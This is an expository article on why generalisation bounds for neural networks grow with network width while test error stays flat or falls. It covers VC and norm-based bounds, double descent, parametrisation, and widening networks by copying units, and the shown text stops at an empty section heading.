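# Why generalisation bounds change with network width when test error does not

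## What a generalisation bound says and how width enters it

A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded this line of work around 1970, and theorists have since proved many such bounds for neural networks. As a network gets wider, meaning its hidden layers have more units, its error on new data usually stays flat or falls, but most of the bounds increase, often by a factor of ten or more.

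### A network with six weights

A network with two layers of weights is enough to show the effect. Its input x is a list of d numbers. A matrix U, with one row for each hidden unit, turns x into h numbers, where h is the width. Each hidden unit then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A second matrix V combines the results into c output scores, normally one per class. The network therefore computes f(x) = V[Ux]₊, where [·]₊ is the ReLU.

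Take d = 2, h = 2 and a single output. Let U have the rows (3, 4) and (0, 5), and let V = (1, −2). Then

f(x) = max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2 max(0, 5x₂),

and the network's answer is "plus" if f(x) is positive and "minus" if it is negative. The network has hd + hc = 6 weights. Every extra hidden unit adds d + c more, so the parameter count rises in proportion to the width. In CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072 and c is 10. A network with h = 32,768 then has about 101 million weights, and the training set holds only 50,000 pictures. Researchers call a network overparameterised when its weights outnumber its training examples like this.

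Suppose the training set of the small network has n = 4 points: (1, 0) with the label plus, and (0, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 1) with the label minus. The network's scores are 3, −6, −3 and 3, so it gets the last point wrong and its training error is 1/4. Its test error is the chance that it mislabels a new point from the same source, and the generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. If the test error were 0.30, the gap would be 0.05. Large networks often fit their training data perfectly, in which case the gap equals the test error.

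The margin of a point measures how close the classification was, which the error rate ignores. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. With a single output, it is the score times the label, counting plus as +1 and minus as −1, so the four margins here are 3, 6, 3 and −3. Most modern bounds replace the training error with a margin loss, which depends on a chosen threshold γ. A point's loss is 1 if its margin is zero or negative, falls linearly as the margin increases, and is 0 once the margin reaches γ. With γ = 4, the four losses are 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 1, which average 0.375. The margin loss is never smaller than the training error.

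### From one function to a whole class

If the six weights were fixed before seeing any data, the gap would be easy to control. Each training point would be like a toss of a biased coin, with the network's true error rate as the bias, and the average of n tosses typically differs from the bias by about 1/√n. This argument fails after training because the weights depend on the same points used to measure the error.

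The usual solution is uniform convergence, a proof method that bounds the gap for every function in a class at once, so the bound applies to whichever function training picks. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) defines the uniform convergence bound as the smallest number that, with high probability over the draw of the training set, is at least as large as the gap of every function in the class. The drawback is that the function with the largest gap determines the bound, even if no training run would find it.

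Bounds of this kind mostly have the form

test error ≤ training margin loss + √(C/n),

with high probability. The quantity C is the capacity. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe it as the number of examples that ensures a test error close to the training error. With n = 50,000, a capacity of 500 gives a second term of 0.1. A capacity of 50,000 gives 1, and the bound is vacuous, since an error rate is never above 1 anyway. A capacity of 5 million gives 10. The full theorems also contain logarithms and a term for the chance of an unlucky training set, but that last term is small. In the version that Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, use, it comes to 0.018 for n = 50,000 and 95% confidence. Nearly everything depends on the size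 of the class.

One measure of that size is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Mohri's lecture slides, *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, use the example of intervals on a line, where each classifier labels the points inside its interval plus and the points outside it minus. Intervals can produce all four labellings of two points, but no interval can contain the outer two of three points and exclude the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. With 1,000 examples, the theorem in the slides limits the gap to about 0.21 for every interval at once, with 95% confidence. VC dimension often increases with the number of parameters, but it need not. Classifiers that take the sign of a sine wave have one adjustable parameter, the frequency, and an infinite VC dimension.

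Rademacher complexity depends on the actual inputs. A fair coin toss assigns each of the n training inputs a random sign, +1 or −1. A function's score is the average of sign times output over the inputs, and the complexity is the mean, over all possible tosses, of the best score in the class. For intervals on two points it is 1, since some interval matches every pattern. On three points, seven of the eight patterns have an exact match, and the best score for the remaining one (+1, −1, +1) is 1/3, so the complexity is 11/12. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia give the extremes. A single function has complexity 0, because it is as likely to disagree with random signs as to agree. The class of all possible labellings has complexity 1, and the resulting bound is that the error rate is at most 1.

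Large neural networks are close to that extreme, since they can fit random labels on their training sets. A useful bound therefore has to apply to a smaller class that still contains the networks training produces. As a linear example, the UBC notes consider functions w·x with the length of w at most B, on inputs of length at most r. For a given set of signs, the best w points along the signed sum of the inputs, so the complexity is B/n times the average length of that sum. Because the signs are random, the cross terms cancel on average, and the average length is at most r√n. The complexity is then at most Br/√n, which depends on the size of the weights but not on how many there are. With a margin loss, whose slope is 1/γ, the capacity is proportional to (Br/γ)².

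### Norms of the small network

The literature has several notions of size to choose from for networks. Three of them apply to one weight matrix at a time.

| Norm | How to compute it | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | root of the sum of squared entries | √50 ≈ 7.07 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| Spectral | largest stretch of any vector | √45 ≈ 6.71 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| (2,1) | sum over units of the length of the incoming weight vector | 5 + 5 = 10 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |

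U stretches the input (1, 3) more than any input in another direction, turning a vector of length 3.16 into (15, 15), which has length 21.2. The ratio of these lengths, 6.71, is the spectral norm of U. V feeds a single output unit, so its three norms are equal. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, write the same sum over units as the (2,1) norm of the transposed matrix, and others write it as a (1,2) norm.

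The path norm takes both layers together. For each hidden unit, multiply the size of its outgoing weight by the length of its incoming weight vector, then add up: 1 × 5 + 2 × 5 = 15. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, explain why it suits ReLU networks. Scaling the input of a ReLU by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so one can move the length of a unit's incoming vector over to its outgoing weight without changing the function. Multiply the first row of U by 10, for instance, and divide the first entry of V by 10. The network computes exactly what it did before and the path norm is still 15, but the product of the two Frobenius norms jumps from 15.8 to about 101. (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues use variants that add up the products of weights along every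 route from an input to an output.)

Any of these norms can also be used to measure the distance from initialisation, which is how far training moved the weights from their random starting values U0 and V0. If U0 had the rows (3, 3) and (0, 4), training would have moved each row of U by a distance of 1. The Frobenius norm of U − U0 would be √2 ≈ 1.41, compared with 7.07 for U, and the path norm would be 3 instead of 15 if these distances replaced the row lengths.

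A norm is meaningful only relative to the margin. Dividing all six weights by 10 leaves every answer of the network the same but shrinks the product of the layer norms by a factor of 100. A bound that combined this product with the plain training error could be made arbitrarily small, and it would be false. The margins also shrink by a factor of 100, so the ratio of norm to margin does not change. For this reason, Neyshabur and colleagues divide by the margin before they compare networks in their 2017 paper.

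### Explicit and implicit width dependence

Some bounds depend explicitly on the width h. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is, up to logarithms, its depth times its number of parameters, so for two layers C doubles when h doubles. These are usually called *parameter-counting* bounds. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) notes that they scale mainly with the size of the network and usually depend on weight norms only through logarithms, while norm-based bounds grow as powers of the norms.

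Explicit dependence on the width h can be harmless. In Lei and Xie's bound, h appears only inside a logarithm under a square root, so increasing the width from 128 to 32,768 raises the square root of ln h by only about 46%.

Implicit dependence is harder to spot because the formula has no h, but the norms in it grow with h in real networks. Suppose that every row of U keeps the length 5 as the network gets wider. The squared Frobenius norm, which enters C, is then 25h: 50 for the small network, 5,000 at h = 200 and 500,000 at h = 20,000. The (2,1) norm is √h times the Frobenius norm whenever all rows have the same length, as in the example, where 10 = √2 × 7.07. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with many layers, for a bound that contains the product of the Frobenius norms but no explicit width or depth. If each of L weight matrices has spectral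 norm 1, rank r and equal singular values (the stretches along its main directions), each squared Frobenius norm is r and the capacity is r^L, where r can be as large as the width allows.

Whether h appears in a formula is therefore weak evidence of how the bound changes with width. To find out, one has to train networks of several widths and evaluate the whole expression with their weights.

### What it means for a bound to fail

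A loose bound is still a true theorem. If a network has a test error of 0.5 and a bound of 30, and a wider one has a test error of 0.45 and a bound of 300, both bounds hold. In the debate about width, a bound is said to fail when it does not follow the test error as the width changes.

Neyshabur and colleagues argue that values like 30 are still useful for comparing networks, even though such a value gives no information about either network on its own. Their own 2018 bound has a capacity far above the number of training examples, and they note that techniques which use the training data can often improve such values a great deal. Relying on future proofs to tighten a bound is reasonable if the bound has the right trend, since it may depend on the right property of the weights and be too large only because the proof introduced a large constant factor. The same argument doesn't work for a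 bound that grows with width, because dividing it by a constant leaves it growing.

In 2017, Neyshabur and co-authors observed that adding hidden units can lower test error even when training error no longer falls, and argued that a good complexity measure should therefore fall as a network gets wider. They also wanted the measure to be much lower for networks trained on real labels than for those trained on random labels, and to correlate with test error when different training methods all reach zero training error. Nagarajan and Kolter ask that a bound vary with width in the same way as the error it bounds.

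The fullest list comes from Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*. They have seven desiderata for a theory that predicts test error:

1. The prediction should track the difficulty of the data. The same network typically has a higher error on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a higher one still if some labels are wrong.
2. It should fall with the number of training examples in the way the true error does.
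3. It should capture differences between architectures.
4. It should capture differences between training algorithms and their settings.
5. It should be close to the true error, and at the very least not vacuous.
6. It should be practical to compute.
7. It should rest on a theorem whose assumptions hold where people apply it.

Width comes under the third. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that performance depends only weakly on the number of parameters once a network is large enough, and they want a theory to "reproduce this relative insensitivity to the number of parameters". They ask for less than Neyshabur and co-authors do. A bound that stayed level from h = 128 to h = 32,768 would meet their requirement without explaining why the wider network does better, while one that grew tenfold over that range would meet neither requirement. Valle-Pérez and Louis concede that their own bound, which does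 well on most of the list, does not capture the effect of width.

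## How test error changes as networks get wider

In the 1990s, practitioners generally believed that a network should have fewer weights than training examples. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996) tested this on a problem with a known solution in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?* They gave random weights to a "teacher" network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output, and recorded its outputs on 2,000 random inputs. They then trained "student" networks with 10 to 50 hidden units on those examples, using ten random starts for each width, without any measures to prevent overfitting. Ten hidden units are enough to copy the teacher exactly, but the students with 40 had the lowest average error, both on the training data and on 5,000 new points.

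They also trained networks to recognise ten people, using five photographs of each person. The smallest network had 6 hidden units and 7,810 weights. The largest had 14 hidden units and 18,210 weights, or 364 for every training photograph, and it made the fewest mistakes on new photographs. Training every network twice as long changed little.

These results don't show whether extra width helps a network that already fits its data, because no student reached zero training error, although a perfect solution existed. Lawrence and colleagues suspected that extra units mainly make training easier by helping gradient descent get past flat regions and poor local minima. They expected the advantage to disappear if the 10-unit students were trained to zero error.

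### Beyond zero training error

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014) studied networks that reach zero training error. They trained two-layer ReLU networks without explicit regularisation on 50,000 MNIST images and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, all shrunk to 100 pixels. They slightly modified the usual loss function so that it becomes exactly zero once the margins are large enough, which gives training a definite end point.

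On MNIST, a network with h = 32 and 3,520 weights classified every training image correctly. Wider networks could not fit the training set any better, but their test error kept falling. It did not go back up even when the weights outnumbered the training images, which happens at about h = 455 for this input size.

One possible explanation is that wider networks can represent the true labelling more accurately. To rule this out, the three researchers trained a very small network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and replaced every label, including the test labels, with that network's answer. A network of that size can represent the new labels perfectly, so extra width cannot make the representation more accurate. On training sets of 2,000 images, test error still fell as width increased past the point at which training error reached zero. Switching 5% of the labels at random caused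 no significant overfitting. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered test error slightly, but the trend with width remained. Replacing stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, with a method that uses the whole training set gave almost the same curves.

Neyshabur and colleagues concluded in 2014 that the optimisation itself favours solutions of low complexity, perhaps of small norm, and that wider networks may have simpler solutions. They did not know which notion of complexity was right.

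In 2018, Neyshabur and colleagues extended the range of widths by training two-layer networks of thirteen sizes, from 8 to 32,768 units, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 units were enough to reach zero training error, but much wider networks had even lower test error. The researchers used no weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation.

The same paper reports results for ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections, trained on CIFAR-10 at eleven widths. Width here means the number of channels, the convolutional counterpart of hidden units. Each version was about 1.4 times as wide as the one before, so the widest had 32 times as many channels as the narrowest and roughly a thousand times as many weights. Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.001 or after 1,000 passes through the data. Test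 error kept falling past the width at which the network fits the training set completely.

The ResNet sweep used no weight decay or dropout, but it did randomly flip and crop the images, which is a mild form of regularisation. The two-layer networks were trained until they reached a target loss, and wider ones needed fewer passes to get there, so differences between widths may also reflect differences in training time.

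### The peak near the width that just fits the data

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that test error can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again as a model grows, a pattern they named double descent. The peak is at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit its training data. Test error follows the U-shaped curve of statistics textbooks up to that size, then falls again as the model grows further, typically to below the bottom of the U.

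One of their examples was a network with a single hidden layer, trained on 4,000 MNIST images with the squared loss. The threshold came where the number of weights equals nc, here 4,000 × 10 = 40,000, or about 50 hidden units. This count applies to the squared loss because fitting it exactly means matching ten output values per image. Correct classification only requires the right score to be the highest, and the 2014 MNIST networks achieved it with less than a hundredth of nc weights. The threshold therefore depends on the loss and the data as well as on the number of weights.

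Belkin and colleagues explained the second descent with a simpler model, in which the hidden units keep their random starting weights and only the output weights are trained. They used the output weights with the smallest norm among those that fit the data. At the threshold, very few solutions exist, and the fitted function has to bend sharply to pass through every point. Adding units makes more solutions available, and the smallest norm among them falls. In a one-dimensional example with 10 data points, the norm of the output weights (scaled by the square root of the number of units) was about 695 with 40 units and 159 with 4,000.

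Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the pattern in modern architectures. They varied the number of channels in ResNet-18 up to the standard width of 64 and trained each version for 4,000 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, test error levelled off around the threshold. When they gave some of the training images random wrong labels, test error peaked there instead. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a peak appeared even without added label noise.

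Nakkiran and colleagues replace the weight count with what they call effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with roughly zero training error. Test error peaks when this number is close to n. Longer training increases effective model complexity. Label noise and data augmentation make the data harder to fit, which moves the peak to wider networks. Nakkiran and colleagues state the hypothesis informally and have no principled way to predict how broad the critical region around the peak will be.

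Later experiments find double descent with noisy labels, but their results differ for clean labels. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports double descent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10% and 20% label noise, with a peak that grows and shifts to larger widths as the noise increases. In *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), test error falls steadily with width when no noise is added, and a clear peak forms only at 10% or 20% noise. The 5% noise in the 2014 experiments was probably too little to produce a visible peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that theory no longer predicts the peak under common practices such as early stopping, and that the peak generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers.

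Double descent slightly weakens the case against the bounds. In a band of widths around the interpolation threshold, especially with noisy labels, wider networks have higher test error, so a bound that grows with the width h changes in the right direction. Most of the disputed comparisons involve networks much wider than that, where test error is flat or falling.

### Learning rate, noise and starting weights

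A comparison across widths also depends on how the experimenter tunes each network. Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019) studied this in *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*. They measured the random error in SGD's steps with a noise scale, which is the learning rate times n, divided by the batch size (and, with momentum m, also by 1 − m). Because a step of a given size matters more when the weights are small, they divided the noise scale by the square of the typical starting weight.

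One study trained fully connected networks with 128 to 1,024 units per layer, convolutional networks and wide residual networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. For each width, it searched over learning rates or batch sizes and ran every setting from 20 random starts. Without batch normalisation, a technique that rescales a layer's values using the current batch, the best normalised noise scale was proportional to the width. The best test accuracy also rose with width.

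At a fixed noise scale below the optimum, though, the networks had very similar test accuracy at all widths, and wider networks were not consistently better. Accuracy improves slowly as the noise approaches the optimum and drops quickly beyond it. A wider network has a higher optimum, so its accuracy can rise further before dropping. Test error can therefore stay the same or fall as these networks get wider, depending on whether the experimenter fixes the noise scale or tunes it for each width.

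Park and colleagues had no theoretical explanation for this, and noise does not fully explain the benefit of width. Their convolutional networks with batch normalisation did better when wider over a broad range of learning rates and batch sizes. They also predicted that the gains from width should eventually stop, because the optimal noise scale keeps growing with width but the achievable noise scale has a maximum. The learning rate cannot exceed the point where training becomes unstable, and the batch size cannot go below one. They could not run networks wide enough to test this prediction.

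The right learning rate for each width depends on the parametrisation, the rule for how the starting weights, layer outputs and updates scale with the width h. In the standard parametrisation, the typical starting weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√h. In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) parametrisation, the starting weights keep their size and each layer divides its output by √h. Park and colleagues found that the best ratio of learning rate to batch size was the same at every width under the standard parametrisation, but grew in proportion to the width under the NTK parametrisation. For each dataset, the 2018 two-layer sweeps used one learning rate and one batch size at every width. If they used the standard parametrisation, as most code does, this should keep all the networks equally close to the best ratio, which makes the comparison between widths fairer than it may look.

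Mean-field parametrisation divides the sum over hidden units by h instead of √h. If training has to change the output by 1, division by √h means the units' contributions have to change by √h in total, or 1/√h each, which is 0.01 at h = 10,000. The hidden units in a very wide network therefore barely change, and the network behaves like a linear model on the features it started with, which is called the kernel or lazy regime. With division by h, each contribution has to change by about 1 however wide the network is.

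The standard parametrisation also ends up in the lazy regime at infinite width if the learning steps are small enough. According to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), real networks plausibly avoid this regime because they have finite width and use larger steps. The maximal-update parametrisation (μP) extends the mean-field idea to deep networks. It sets the starting weights and a multiplier for each layer so that the features keep changing by a similar amount as the width grows.

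### How closely networks of different widths agree

μP lets researchers test whether a wider network computes a different function. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained networks of many widths and compared their losses, outputs on individual test points and internal representations. In the main experiments, except those on ImageNet, each example was used only once, so the networks could not rely on memorisation and the loss on each new batch was in effect a test loss.

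How wide a network had to be before its loss curve stopped changing depended on the task:

| Data | Network | Width at which loss curves nearly agree | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | ResNet | 128 | one pass |
| ImageNet, large photographs | ResNet | about 512 | four passes, heavy augmentation |
| Wikitext-103, Wikipedia text | transformer | about 4,000 | one pass |

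These are ordinary sizes, since GPT-3 had a width of 12,288. Outputs on individual test points also converged towards those of the widest network.

This evidence is the most problematic for the bounds. Two networks that give nearly the same outputs on test points have nearly the same test error. If the bound is ten times larger for the wider one, the increase comes from how the weights represent the function, because the function itself has hardly changed.

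Networks of different widths drift apart during training. On ImageNet and Wikitext, the narrower networks fell behind first, and the gaps grew with every further step. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks removes the error caused by random initialisation, but a single wide network still did better than such an ensemble. Training loss as a function of width h fitted the curve A·h^(−β) + D almost perfectly, with a different exponent β for each dataset. Loss was therefore still falling with width, but towards a floor D, so the same curve can describe error that falls at small widths and is nearly flat at large ones.

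When Vyas and colleagues trained networks on many passes through the same 200,000 images, the differences in test error between widths still shrank to almost nothing as the networks got wider. The differences did not shrink this much with 50,000 images and half the labels wrong, and some ensembles of narrower networks beat ensembles of wider ones. Here again, the exceptions occurred when the network had noise to memorise.

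Work from 2026 mostly measures whether the best learning rate stays the same as width increases, which is less direct evidence of how test error changes. In *DistP* (2026), which concerns training on several machines that only occasionally average their weights, the best rate shifts with width under the standard parametrisation. Under a μP-style rule it stays the same, and the validation loss is lower. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that the best rate also shifts with width for nGPT, a transformer with normalised weights, but that a change of parametrisation makes it almost perfectly stable without hurting performance. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) also measures how far each parametrisation's loss is from the best available, because the best learning rate can stay the same across widths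 even when the loss is worse than it could be.

The stability is also mainly a feature of early training, and extending it requires changes to weight decay, according to research cited in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). Similarly, Vyas and colleagues found that networks of different widths differ more late in training. They limit their claim to a fixed training time, so it does not cover the two-layer networks of 2018, which were trained to a fixed loss.

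## The VC dimension bound

The VC bound depends on nothing about a network except its architecture. Let D be the VC dimension of the class of all functions that an architecture can compute. For problems with two classes, Valle-Pérez and Louis write the bound as

generalisation gap ≤ K √((D + ln(1/δ))/n),

where K is a fixed constant. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, this holds for every function in the class at once. If the architecture can always fit the data perfectly and training does so, a sharper version applies. The test error is then at most a constant times (D + ln(1/δ))/n, without the square root.

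The proof counts labellings. Functions that give the same labels to all the training points have the same training error, so an infinite class behaves like a finite list with one entry per labelling. A second, imaginary sample stands in for the test data. For a single entry, the chance of a large gap between training and test error falls exponentially with n. For N entries, the chance that any of them has a large gap is at most N times greater, which gives a bound of roughly √(ln N/n). Intervals on a line can label 1,000 points in 500,501 ways, so ln N is about 13. If they could produce all 2^1000 labellings, ln N would be 693 and would keep growing in proportion to n. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class with finite VC dimension D can produce at most (en/D)^D labellings once n exceeds D, so ln N grows only logarithmically with n.

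### Why the bound rises with width

A wide network can compute every function that a narrower one can, because setting the outgoing weights of the extra units to zero removes their effect. Widening therefore adds functions to the class without removing any, so the largest gap in the class can only stay the same or rise.

A construction by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, shows what one extra unit can do. Choose a direction in which the training points all have different positions, and give every hidden unit that direction as its incoming weights. Each unit also has its own threshold, which it subtracts before applying the ReLU. If the points are at positions 1, 2 and 3 and the thresholds are 0, 1 and 2, the network is

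f(x) = w₁ max(0, x) + w₂ max(0, x − 1) + w₃ max(0, x − 2).

Suppose the outputs should be 1, −1 and 1. Only the first unit is active at the first point, so w₁ = 1. Setting w₂ = −3 then corrects the output at the second point without changing the first, and w₃ = 4 corrects the third. The same steps let a network with h hidden units fit any labels on any h distinct points, so D is at least h.

The VC dimension actually grows faster, by about d points for each new unit. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. For two-layer networks, Neyshabur and colleagues (2018) list the capacity as dh, up to logarithmic factors.

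The proof of the upper limit treats the data as fixed and the weights as variables. Take m points and a two-layer network with one output. Whether a hidden unit is active on a given point depends on the sign of a linear function of the weights. The hm signs divide the space of all weights into regions, and within one region each unit is either on or off for each point. The output on every point is then a fixed polynomial of degree 2 in the weights. A theorem about polynomials limits both the number of regions and the number of labellings within each region, and the product of the two limits is

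4 (2em/d)^(hd) (4em/W)^W, where W = hd + h.

Width enters the bound through the number of weights, which is in the exponents. The class can label m points in every way only if this product is at least 2^m. For the network with six weights from the first section (d = 2, h = 2), the product falls below 2^m at m = 76, so D is at most 75. With four hidden units the limit is 157. Both limits are very loose for such small networks, but the limit roughly doubles when the width doubles, as it does for large networks.

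Depth multiplies the VC dimension because a single weight can store many labels. To prove their lower bound, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues arrange the points in a grid and store each row's labels as the binary digits of one weight, for example 0.1011 for plus, minus, plus, plus. The first layer selects the row's weight, later layers extract its digits, and the network outputs the digit for the point's column. A deeper network can extract more digits, but this requires very precise weights. Neyshabur and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper that the capacity is linear in the number of weights if their precision is finite. In two-layer networks the depth factor is the same at every width, so it does not affect the comparison between widths.

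### The numbers for CIFAR-10

If we ignore the constant, the depth factor and the logarithm, the capacity of a two-layer network is its number of weights, h(d + c). For CIFAR-10 this is 3,082h, and n is 50,000.

| Width h | Weights | Weights / n | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24,656 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 128 | 394,496 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,024 | 3,155,968 | 63 | 7.9 |
| 32,768 | 100,990,976 | 2,020 | 45 |

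(The VC dimension strictly applies to two classes, but a network that only separates one class from the other nine has almost as many weights.)

The square root exceeds 1 for networks with 17 or more hidden units. This matches the general rule in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, that a VC bound becomes useful only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters. From 128 units, which are enough to fit the training set, to 32,768 units, the square root rises by a factor of 16 while test error falls. Including the logarithm raises the factor to about 19. The sharper version of the bound, which takes account of the perfect fit, has a worse trend because it has no square root and rises by a factor of 256. In the ResNet-18 experiments, the widest network had about a thousand times as many weights as the narrowest, so the square root rises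 about 32-fold.

### Why a better proof would not help

According to Valle-Pérez and Louis, the VC bound is optimal, up to a constant, among bounds that depend only on the class. To see why, suppose the data consist of D equally likely points that the class can label in every possible way, with some fixed labels. A training set of n ≤ D/2 examples misses at least half of these points. The class contains a function that is right on every training point and wrong on all the others, so its training error is 0 and its test error is at least 1/2. A bound that covers every function in the class and every data distribution must therefore be at least 1/2 whenever n ≤ D/2. Widening the network increases D, so this limit applies to larger training sets.

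Photographs and trained networks are nothing like this example. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress that a class must have finite capacity for a guarantee to hold for all data distributions. A network from a much larger class can still generalise well on particular data, but the theorem cannot guarantee it. The VC bound is therefore correct for wide networks, but it describes the worst case and is of little use for predicting their test error.

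In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved that if n is at most D/2, any estimate of test error, even one that uses the training set and the learned function as well as the class, is wrong by about 1/8 or more for a large share of the possible combinations of training algorithm and data distribution. They argue that this covers most of the norm-based bounds, but acknowledge that other researchers disagree. Their result still allows a bound to be accurate for one algorithm on one kind of data, if the bound relies on assumptions about them.

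*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a bound that replaces the width factor in the VC dimension with an effective rank for each layer, which can be much smaller than the width.

### Random labels

One could defend the VC bound by arguing that training reaches only a small part of the class, and that this part has a low VC dimension. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the same networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels, using the same training settings, including the learning-rate schedule. The table gives the generalisation gaps in percentage points for networks trained without weight decay or random cropping.

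| Network | Weights | Gap, true labels | Gap, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 14.3 | 90.2 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 23.9 | 90.0 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 47.6 | 89.5 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 49.5 | 88.7 |

Each network fitted more than 99% of the random labels, and its test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. A larger Inception network fitted 95% of random labels on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes. Networks could also fit CIFAR-10 labels when the images were pure noise.

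The VC bound depends only on the architecture, so it has the same value for the true and random labels. It must be at least 0.9 to hold for the random labels, so it is at least 0.9 for the true labels too, even though the Inception network's gap there is only 0.14. Sterkenburg and colleagues address the defence that training can reach only a simple set of functions. They explain that, if this were so, the network would have had a high training error on the random labels.

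The experiment did not vary network width, but it is relevant to width because it rules out any class-wide explanation. A useful bound has to include something that differs between two networks with the same architecture, and the weights are the obvious candidate.

### Random weights that fit the data

The training algorithm can matter even when the function class stays the same. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a standard simplified model of neural networks. The task is to reconstruct an unknown low-rank matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. In the simplest version, the model is a product of two weight matrices with h hidden units between them and no activation function. Once h is at least the smaller dimension of the unknown matrix, the model can represent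 every matrix of that size, so widening it further adds no functions.

They compared gradient descent from small random starting weights with a method called guess and check, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random until they fit the measurements. In one experiment, they used 15 measurements of an unknown 5 × 5 matrix of rank 1, which left 10 independent combinations of its 25 entries for testing.

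The solutions from guess and check got worse as width increased, until they were no better than a single random draw that ignored the measurements. Gradient descent did well at every width with no activation function and with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. It did less well with leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of each negative input.

Each entry of the product is a sum of h random terms, scaled to keep its typical size constant. As h grows, the entries behave increasingly like independent draws from a normal distribution. In the limit, the 15 measured combinations contain no information about the other 10, so selecting draws that fit the measurements does not improve the rest. Alexander and colleagues proved that the advantage of a fitted draw over an arbitrary one vanishes as width increases, at a rate of at least 1/√h for normally distributed weights. An earlier theorem guarantees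 that gradient descent gives good results in the two-layer version without an activation function if the starting weights are extremely small.

At any given width, both methods choose from the same class and fit the data, so the difference in test error comes from how they choose. Width also matters when the class stays the same, because it affects which matrices random weights are likely to produce. The VC dimension depends only on the class, so it does not capture either effect.

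The theorem does not cover ReLU networks. It also assumes a fixed tolerance for the training loss, so guess and check might still work with a stricter tolerance. Guess and check improved as the number of layers increased, which is the opposite of the effect of width.

Evidence from image classification is less favourable to gradient descent. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied small convolutional ReLU networks with weights restricted to +1 or −1, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate the distribution of test accuracy across all weight settings that fit the training data, and compared the most common accuracy with that of gradient descent. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. The functions that random weights tend to produce may therefore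 account for more of the good test error in ReLU networks on images than in matrix factorisation, although these experiments used very small training sets.

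## A network widened by copying its hidden units

We can test whether a bound that uses the trained weights depends on width by widening a network without changing the function it computes. One way is to replace every hidden unit with k copies that have the same incoming weights, and divide all the outgoing weights by k. On any input, each copy produces the same value as the original unit, so together the k copies contribute what the original did. Every score, margin and error rate stays the same, so any increase in the bound comes from the weights alone.

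Engineers use this operation to enlarge trained networks. *Net2Net* (2015) describes it as a way to create a wider "student" network that initially computes the same function as its "teacher", and *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) applies it to language models. Both papers add a little noise to the copies, because identical units would otherwise receive the same updates and stay identical.

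### The effect on each norm

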